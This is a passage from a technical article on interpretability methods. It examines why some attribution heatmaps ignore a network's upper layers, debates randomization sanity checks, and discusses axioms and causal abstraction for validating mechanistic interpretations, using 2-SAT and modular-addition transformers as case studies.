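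Signed shares don't have to behave this way. In the max network at (3, 2), LRP-0 multiplies the score of $h_1$ by 3 to get its contribution to $x_1$ and by −2 to get its contribution to $x_2$. For $h_3$, the multipliers are 0.6 and 0.4. The factor is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, which is above 1, so differences grow. The z+ rule replaces 3 and −2 with 1 and 0, which lowers the factor to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Dropping negative contributions makes the z+ rule continuous, but it also weakens the influence of the layers above.

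For layers of any size, the proof in *When Explanations Lie* follows the angles between columns. Multiply the matrices together, starting from the input, and let $s_n$ be the cosine of the largest angle between any two columns of the product after $n$ layers. One more non-negative matrix turns each column into a mixture of the old ones, with non-negative coefficients. If the old columns $v_i$ have length 1, and the two new columns furthest apart have coefficients $a_i$ and $b_j$, then

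$$s_{n+1} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \langle v_i, v_j \rangle}{\lVert \sum_i a_i v_i \rVert \, \lVert \sum_j b_j v_j \rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, s_n}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_j b_j\right)} = s_n.$$

The inequality holds because no two old columns have a cosine below $s_n$, and because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. The largest angle between columns therefore can't increase. Since $s_n$ never decreases and can't exceed 1, it must approach a limit. The rest of the proof shows that this limit is 1, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. All columns of the product then point in one direction $c$, so the product is a rank-one matrix, $c\,\gamma^\top$. It turns any list of relevances $v$ from the layers above into $c$ multiplied by the number $\gamma^\top v$. The upper layers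 can therefore change the heatmap's overall strength or sign, but not the relative relevance of its pixels.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so it doesn't by itself show that a sixteen-layer network has a problem. The team therefore simulated products of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error. Convergence can be slower in convolutional layers, because each neuron passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood. With filters that cover a single position, the columns converge separately at each position, and the upper layers can still determine how bright each region is.

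### Measuring the loss at each layer

The same paper introduces a measure called cosine similarity convergence, which shows where in the backward pass this information disappears. One picks an upper layer, discards its actual relevances and substitutes a list of random numbers. The chosen method carries these numbers down to the input as usual. One then repeats this with a second random list and computes the cosine between the two results at every layer on the way. A value near 1 at some layer means that the scores there hardly depend on what came from above. (With random lists of mixed sign, a value near −1 would mean the same.)

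Sixt, Granz and Landgraf ran this test with five random lists for each of the 200 images. All the methods they tested reached a cosine of at least 0.99 except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, LRP-α5β4. LRP-α5β4 passes down more negative relevance than the usual versions, and its heatmaps were noisy. Under the z+ rule, the median cosine exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

DeepLIFT also treats positive and negative contributions separately, but it succeeds because it lets the two kinds mix. Relevance changes sign when it passes through a negative weight. To test this explanation, the team built a version without the mixing, in which positive weights carry only positive relevance and negative weights only negative relevance. The theorem then applies to each of the two streams, and this version converged about as fast as the z+ rule, as predicted. Guided backpropagation needs a separate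 explanation because it applies a ReLU to the gradient itself, so its backward pass is no longer a product of matrices.

LRP practitioners had already noticed that some heatmaps barely differed between classes, which was one reason for mixing rules within a network. When VGG-16 uses LRP-0 in its fully connected layers and an LRP-αβ rule in its convolutional layers, the measure shows that the random lists stay different through the fully connected layers and start to align in the convolutional ones. Randomizing the network then changes which regions are bright, but not the fine detail inside them. The mixture didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few small filters are enough to connect every position.

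### Reference points that can justify anything

Researchers have often defended LRP with deep Taylor decomposition, which expands each neuron's relevance around a reference point. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) looked for a flaw in the theory that would explain why methods based on it ignore upper layers. They concluded that the theory constrains the explanation too little.

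The choice of reference point matters even for a linear function. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$ and let the input be (1, 1). Under the theory, the reference point should be one where the output is zero, which is true of every point with $x_1 = -x_2$. The scores are (1, 1) from (0, 0), (0, 2) from (1, −1), and (4, −2) from (−3, 3). Each pair of scores adds up to the output of 2.

In a deep network, the reference points can also move when the input changes. For the neuron $h_1$ in the max network, the z+ rule's reference point is (2, 2) at the input (3, 2), but (1, 1) at (3, 1). Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the reference points stay fixed under small changes of the input, the theory gives scores of much the same form as Gradient × Input. If the reference points can move, one can choose them to produce any explanation.

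The theory also requires the reference point to be on the same linear piece of the network as the input, because the gradient on another piece may be completely different. The version used in practice doesn't enforce this, and in a small test network, a substantial number of inputs had reference points on a different piece. Sixt and Landgraf add that Shapley values follow from four axioms, whereas deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result. Because the derivation can't justify trusting the LRP rules, they have to be tested, although none of this proves that a particular rule gives bad heatmaps.

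### How much should a heatmap change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues, a group that includes several of LRP's developers, responded to the randomization tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which they presented at CVPR in 2023. They accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but object to ranking explanation methods by how much their heatmaps change under randomization.

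Noise is one reason. For two patches $A$ and $B$ of the heatmaps before and after randomization, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random scores each time would pass with top marks. The test therefore favours the shattered gradients of deep networks.

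The other reason is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it. By the null-feature axiom, that pixel must score zero both before and after randomization, so a faithful method's heatmaps must keep some similarity. Skip connections preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP heatmap also barely changed, which is arguably the correct result.

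Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and both feed into a neuron with random weights. If the active group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Regions with strong activations just below the randomized layers will therefore usually dominate the heatmaps of both the original and the randomized network.

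Binder and colleagues supported this with an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were much better at finding regions that mattered to the output than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which the randomization test had ranked higher. The team concludes that the test should be used only to check whether randomization has any effect on an explanation, not to compare methods that pass.

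That seems right, but the z+ rule still fails the comparison of cat and spaniel, which uses one trained network with all its weights intact. Leftover structure from a half-randomized network therefore can't explain the result. Strong activations might make both heatmaps highlight the animals and ignore the carpet, but they don't explain why the two are practically the same image. The occlusion results are compatible with this failure because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a heatmap of whatever activates the network strongly will highlight the pixels that matter even if it doesn't distinguish between classes.

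Using images with a single object also affects the randomization test itself. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld built images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. A good heatmap should highlight a different object for each network, and a random network provides a third heatmap for comparison. The gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks. When a method fails on ordinary photographs, this may therefore be partly because the object in them is the most prominent thing for any network, trained or not.

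### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two versions of the test to address these objections. Each version either randomizes from the bottom up or evaluates the result only after every layer is random, so no trained lower layers remain to affect the heatmap.

The first version removes noise from each heatmap by averaging it over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, then computes the similarity as before. Gradient methods did worse under this version, as the criticism predicted, while the z+ rule and guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So in this experiment, noise accounted for only a small part of the gradient methods' lead.

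The second version drops similarity altogether. It sorts a heatmap's scores into $B$ bins, lets $p_i$ be the fraction of scores in bin $i$, and computes the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i,$$

which is low if most scores are alike and high if they spread over many bins. The result is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful explanation to become more disordered when its network does. They compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently the best. None came close to the disorder of purely random scores either.

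A method that always outputs noise no longer gets the best score, because its entropy is the same before and after randomization. But entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image. If a heatmap's relevance all moved from the cat to the dog, its histogram would stay the same and the heatmap would count as unchanged. The second version is therefore a weak test for the original failure. Explaining two different classes with one network is a simpler and more direct test.

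### Randomization tests on transformers

Recent work has applied the original procedure, without these revisions, to vision transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier designed to show each patch's contribution. Randomizing its layers from the top down produced heatmaps with little similarity to the originals, though the similarity was somewhat higher by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation. The paper interprets this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result is better evidence for the weaker claim that the heatmaps depend on the learned weights, because noisy heatmaps would also have little similarity before and after randomization.

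The rank-one argument suggests that some transformer explanations could have the same problem. Attention weights are never negative, so the matrix product in attention rollout should also approach rank one with depth, though more slowly because rollout adds the identity matrix at each layer to represent skip connections. For LRP, whether the argument applies depends on the rule used in the linear layers. LRP-ε keeps negative contributions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but LRP-γ with a large γ could fail as the z+ rule does. CP-LRP with LRP-γ has a high faithfulness score, but this doesn't establish whether its explanations differ between two classes. Measuring the cosine similarity between the two classes' explanations at each layer would show how much of the difference reaches the input.

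## Axioms for explanations of a network's internal algorithm

An attribution method could pass every test so far and still leave out what the network does with its inputs. For example, a network can add three numbers by computing $x + y$ at one location, carrying $z$ along at another, and then adding the two. For the input (1, 2, 3), both locations hold a 3, and Gradient × Input gives both a score of 3. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use this adder as their main example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, and object that we can't tell from a single number per location which quantities the network combined there.

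A mechanistic interpretation explains a network by a program that a person can read, with steps that correspond to the network's layers or components. For the max network, the first step could compute the sum of the inputs and the gap between them, and the second could halve their total. Attribution scores describe one prediction, but this program is meant to describe the network on every input, and any of its steps could be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make falsifiability part of their definition of the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In practice, each team has mostly chosen its own tests. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose a common set of axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, which they first circulated in 2024 and then published at the machine learning conference ICML.

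### Four axioms

The network computes with lists of real numbers and the program with symbols, such as whole numbers or true and false, so comparing them takes a translation in each direction. An abstraction function $\alpha_i$ reads the symbols off the network's activations after component $i$. A concretization function $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into activations. (Both ideas come from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing software.)

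In the max network, $\alpha_1$ can compute the gap as $h_1 + h_2$ and take the sum from $h_3$, and $\gamma_1$ can return the list (gap, 0, sum). At the input (2, 3), the hidden activations are (0, 1, 5) and $\gamma_1$ returns (1, 0, 5). The two lists differ, but the rest of the network computes 3 from both.

The axioms apply to a network divided into components and a program divided into the same number of steps, $g_1, g_2, \ldots$. On input $x$, the network's activations after component $i$ are $A_i(x)$, and the program's symbols after step $i$ are $S_i(x)$. The part of the network above component $i$ is $T_i$, and the network's final answer, such as its top class, is $F(x)$. Each axiom must hold for every $i$, with $x$ drawn at random from a chosen distribution.

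| Axiom | Statement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\Pr[\alpha_i(A_i(x)) = S_i(x)] \ge 1 - \epsilon$ |
| Component equivalence | $\Pr[\alpha_i(A_i(x)) = g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(A_{i-1}(x)))] \ge 1 - \epsilon$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $\Pr[T_i(\gamma_i(S_i(x))) = F(x)] \ge 1 - \epsilon$ |
| Component replaceability | $\Pr[T_i(\gamma_i(g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(A_{i-1}(x))))) = F(x)] \ge 1 - \epsilon$ |

The equivalence axioms compare the program's internal states with the network's. For prefix equivalence, the program runs from the beginning up to step $i$, while for component equivalence, only step $i$ runs, starting from symbols that $\alpha_{i-1}$ extracts from the network's activations. The replaceability axioms test whether the network's answer changes when the program's result is translated back into activations and the network finishes the computation from there.

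The tolerance ε is the highest acceptable failure rate. To estimate it, Palumbo and colleagues count failures on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the estimate is slightly above zero even when they observe no failures. They set no threshold for ε. An interpretation is ε-accurate if it satisfies all four axioms with that ε at every component, so the claim that an interpretation satisfies the axioms means little unless ε is given.

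They also state two informal axioms about compiling the program back into a network. The strong version requires a compiler that reproduces the original network exactly, including its weights. The weak version requires only that the compiled network have the same architecture and number of parameters. They tested neither, because both are hard to establish.

Further versions extend the four axioms from a chain of components to an arbitrary graph. In a graph, two components may compute the same thing, so a wrong description of one can go unnoticed because the other still supplies the right value. A preliminary axiom addresses this by replacing several components at once, but nobody can yet check it efficiently.

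### Small errors add up

Suppose a network has 100 layers, each of which copies a whole number between 1 and 100 to the next. A proposed explanation is a program with 100 steps, in which step $i$ turns the number $i$ into 0 and copies everything else. If all inputs are equally likely, each step is right 99% of the time when given the network's real activations. Replacing any one layer with the matching step leaves 99% of the network's answers unchanged. Both component axioms therefore hold with an error rate of 0.01.

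When run from beginning to end, the program turns 1 into 0 at the first step, 2 into 0 at the next, and so on. After 50 steps it is wrong for half the inputs, and after 100 it outputs 0 for all of them. The prefix axioms detect this because they carry each step's mistakes into the next.

This is the worst case for prefix equivalence. If the program's first $i$ steps give the right symbols and step $i + 1$ is right on the network's real activations, then the first $i + 1$ steps must also give the right symbols. Each step can therefore add at most its own error rate $\epsilon_0$, so the total error after $i$ steps is at most $i\epsilon_0$. If the errors were independent, the bound would be $1 - (1 - \epsilon_0)^i$, or about 63% after 100 steps.

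No such limit follows for replaceability in general. Component replaceability guarantees the right final answer after one replacement, but not the right symbols for the program's next step. Palumbo and colleagues derive a limit only by assuming that $\gamma_i$ exactly undoes $\alpha_i$ and that every network component is invertible, which a ReLU layer usually isn't.

### A transformer that checks logical formulas

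Their main case study is a small transformer that they trained to solve 2-SAT problems. An input is a formula such as $(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$, and the network must predict whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Each formula had up to five variables and ten clauses, each joining two variables or their negations. The network had two blocks and reached 99.76% accuracy.

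Its attention patterns suggested that the first block parses the formula. In each clause, the position of the second variable attended mainly to the two variables of that clause. In the second block, only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons had a noticeable effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed towards "satisfiable". Each responded to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so the network can afford to try them all. The proposed program has three steps:

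1. Read the input as a list of ten clauses.
2. Evaluate the formula under various assignments, giving one true or false value per neuron.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if any of these values is true.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two kinds of description for the neurons in the middle step. The simpler kind is a list of assignments, which predicts that the neuron is on if any of them satisfies the formula. The second kind is a small decision tree, which can also include exceptions. For example, one neuron is on if a certain assignment satisfies the formula and two others don't.

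| Axiom | Parsing | Evaluation, trees | Evaluation, lists | Final answer, trees | Final answer, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.00004 | 0.182 | 0.309 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |
| Component equivalence | 0.00004 | 0.182 | 0.309 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0029 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

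The table gives the measured ε after each step. The parser's 0.00004 means that the clauses matched on every test formula, if $x_0 \lor x_1$ and $x_1 \lor x_0$ count as the same clause. If the order matters, ε rises to 0.849. Despite this match, writing the clauses back into the network changed about 4% of its answers. Palumbo and colleagues built a standard list of activations for each clause, ignoring the other clauses, and filled the remaining positions with averages. This translation removed some information that the network uses.

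At the evaluation step, the two kinds of test rank the descriptions differently. The simple lists get the internal state wrong for 31% of formulas and the trees for 18%. But when they replace the first two components, the lists change only 0.3% of the answers, while the trees change 1.3%. A state counts as wrong if any of its 34 values doesn't match, so the 18% would correspond to about 0.6% per neuron if the neurons' errors were independent.

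The errors also shrink from 0.182 to 0.0128 at the last step, because it needs only one true value and often gives the right answer despite a mistake in one neuron. A worst-case calculation from the component results would therefore have greatly understated the program's reliability.

To see what component tests miss, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the parser's clauses with random ones, which gave nearly one formula in ten at least one false clause. The component results for the two later steps did not change, because those tests start from the real network's activations. The prefix equivalence results rose from 0.182 to 0.212 after the evaluation step and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 at the end.

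### Modular addition

The other case study applies the axioms to an interpretation from 2023. Neel Nanda and colleagues had trained a transformer with a single block to compute $a + b$ modulo 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They concluded that it uses trigonometry. The network first represents $a$ and $b$ by sines and cosines at five frequencies, $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It then combines them into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a + b)$. Finally, for every possible answer $c$, it computes

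$$\sum_k \cos\bigl(w_k (a + b - c)\bigr)$$

and picks the $c$ with the largest total. When $c$ is the correct remainder, all five cosines equal 1.

Nanda and colleagues tested the steps one at a time. Palumbo and colleagues added the prefix tests and reported a single ε of 0.000335, which corresponds to a perfect match on the test data.

The match is less impressive after the middle step, where the program's symbols are the sines and cosines of $w_k(a + b)$. Real numbers almost never agree exactly, so the equivalence axioms need some form of rounding. With rounding to one decimal place, ε was 1, meaning the network's state didn't match the program's on any input. The test is strict because all ten numbers have to round to the same values, but one decimal place is quite forgiving. To get the perfect result, the team instead counted two states as equal if they have identical effects on everything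 that follows, which turned the comparison of internal states at that step into another comparison of outputs. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the equivalence axioms can validate. The results support the trigonometric program as a replacement for the network, but they give only weak evidence that the middle layer holds the exact values in the program.

Both networks are tiny compared with current language models. Palumbo and colleagues also sketch how to test a published explanation of how a larger model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". They didn't run the test because the explanation doesn't specify how the network combines information from several attention heads that do the same job, though adding enough detail to make it testable would itself be progress.

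### Swapping activations between inputs

Causal abstraction is an older way to test such programs. It uses interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. To check whether the adder stores $x + y$ at some location, we run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations at that location, and paste them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network now outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree under these interventions for all pairs of inputs and every variable in the program.

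In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the program produce the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses swaps during training to make a network follow a given program. In the 2021 study that introduced the adder, Geiger and colleagues tested networks on a difficult task of logical inference between sentences. A BERT-based classifier with 88% accuracy partly followed the tree-shaped program that had generated the correct answers. A simpler network with 46% accuracy showed no sign of following it.

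Palumbo and colleagues call causal abstraction complementary to their axioms but make two criticisms. First, causal abstraction has a counterpart of $\alpha$ but none of $\gamma$, so one can't express the replaceability axioms in it directly. Second, interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so it doesn't check whether the intermediate steps match. In their example, a network stores $1/x$ at a step where the program stores $x$, but both always produce the same output. Replacing the stored value with the one from another input changes both outputs in the same way, so they still match after every swap. Prefix equivalence can detect the mismatch in the stored values if $\alpha$ has to be linear, because no linear function turns $1/x$ into $x$ for more than a few values.

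A defender could answer that the theory itself does compare internal states. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, require

$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)\bigr) = \mathrm{Solve}\bigl(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the network after an intervention $I$, $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}$ is the program after the corresponding intervention, Solve gives the values of all variables, and τ translates them. Their graded version lets the user choose how to measure the similarity of the two states. The criticism therefore applies to the usual metric and not to the theory. As for $\gamma$, they point out that the inverse of τ can play this role. Palumbo and colleagues reply that many different activations may translate into the same symbol. The inverse is then a whole set, and running the network on a set of activations may not be feasible.

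Swaps also have the advantage of using activations the network itself produced. A replaceability test uses activations that $\gamma$ constructs, so its result depends partly on how well $\gamma$ translates back into activations. In the 2-SAT network, a neuron counted as on if its activation exceeded 0.5, but $\gamma$ set such neurons to 2. Without this amplification, ε rose from 0.0128 to 0.249 for the decision trees.

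A swap can also combine parts of two inputs, which none of the four axioms does. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues simplify the max network to a program that checks whether $x_1 \ge x_2$ and outputs $x_1$ if so and $x_2$ otherwise. They present the program as an exact abstraction in which the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold the result of the check, but a swap contradicts this. If we paste $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$ from the input (3, 2) into a run on (7, 1), where $h_3 = 8$, the program still predicts 7, because the check has the same result for both inputs. The network outputs half of 1 + 0 + 8, or 4.5. The other program, which halves the total of the sum and the gap, correctly predicts 4.5, because the two neurons hold the size of the gap as well as its direction.

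The comparing program satisfies the four axioms for a chain of steps with no errors, as long as its first step passes on both inputs along with the result of the check. The full hidden layer contains enough information for $\alpha_1$ to recover all three values.

Swaps also involve an arbitrary choice. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* notes that the theory doesn't determine which interventions to evaluate, so a high accuracy may partly reflect a selection of easy ones. The axioms have the same weakness because they require choosing an input distribution.

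### When do two networks share an interpretation?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. Researchers could then study a small network in place of a large one that runs the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, unlike under implementation invariance, explanations can differ if the algorithms do.

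Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva create samples. They alter components of a network that play no part in the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then check whether two variants of the first network have activations at least as similar to each other as one of them has to a variant of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. They repeat the comparison with the networks' roles reversed. If the algorithms are the same, the answer should be yes about half the time. With $s$ positive answers in $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, their score is

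$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

which they call congruity. It equals 1 if the answers look like coin tosses. If a network's variants always resemble each other more than they resemble the other network's, it equals 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how much two algorithms differ.

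Earlier research found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different mechanisms on the sentence-completion task with John and Mary. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia counted as equivalent to the 160-million-parameter one, which agrees with the earlier findings. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

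They also prove bounds relating the similarity of two networks' representations to the similarity of their interpretations. If two networks give nearly the same outputs but have very different representations, their interpretations must differ. Similar representations imply similar interpretations only if each interpretation leaves little freedom in how a network can implement it. A vague interpretation fits so many networks that similar representations are only weak evidence of similar interpretations.

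A low congruity score may be harder to interpret than a high one. All the variants of a pre-trained model come from the same trained weights, so they could resemble each other more than they resemble an independently trained network that uses the same algorithm. That would lower the score even when the algorithms match.

### One network can have several valid interpretations

Three programs satisfy all four axioms for the max network without a single error, for whole-number inputs that aren't negative:

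| First step | Symbols at (3, 2) | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the sum and the gap | 5, 1 | Halve their total |
| Keep both inputs and check which is larger | 3, 2, "the first" | Return that input |
| Find the larger input | 3 | Return it |

The last program explains almost nothing about how the network works. It passes because $\alpha_1$ can compute $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)$, which is the network's own second layer, and attribute the result to the program's first step. Its $\gamma_1$ turns the answer 3 into the activations (0, 0, 6). Restricting translations to linear functions would separate $x$ from $1/x$, but it wouldn't exclude this program because both of its translations are linear.

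The same trick works on a larger scale. A proposed program for the 2-SAT network could solve the formula in its first step and then repeat the answer. If each $\alpha_i$ runs the rest of the network, and each $\gamma_i$ returns any activations that lead to the given answer, the program fails only where the network itself gives a wrong answer, on about 0.24% of formulas. Its ε would be lower than the one measured for the program with the decision trees, even though that program describes the network far better. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that, with unrestricted translations, the axioms can't separate a true account from one that hides meaningful computation in the translations, although an analyst who wants the complexity in the interpretation itself would prefer the true one. They regard the four axioms as a minimal set, "necessary albeit may not be sufficient in all cases".

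Two results from 2025, both cited by Sun and Toneva, show that causal abstraction has the same difficulty. Méloux and colleagues found that one circuit can have several valid interpretations and that one interpretation can fit several circuits, whether researchers start from the algorithm or from the network's components. Sutter and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, almost any network can count as an implementation of an algorithm if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers therefore need to publish a mechanistic interpretation's translations along with its program, so that readers can judge how much of the computation the translations perform.
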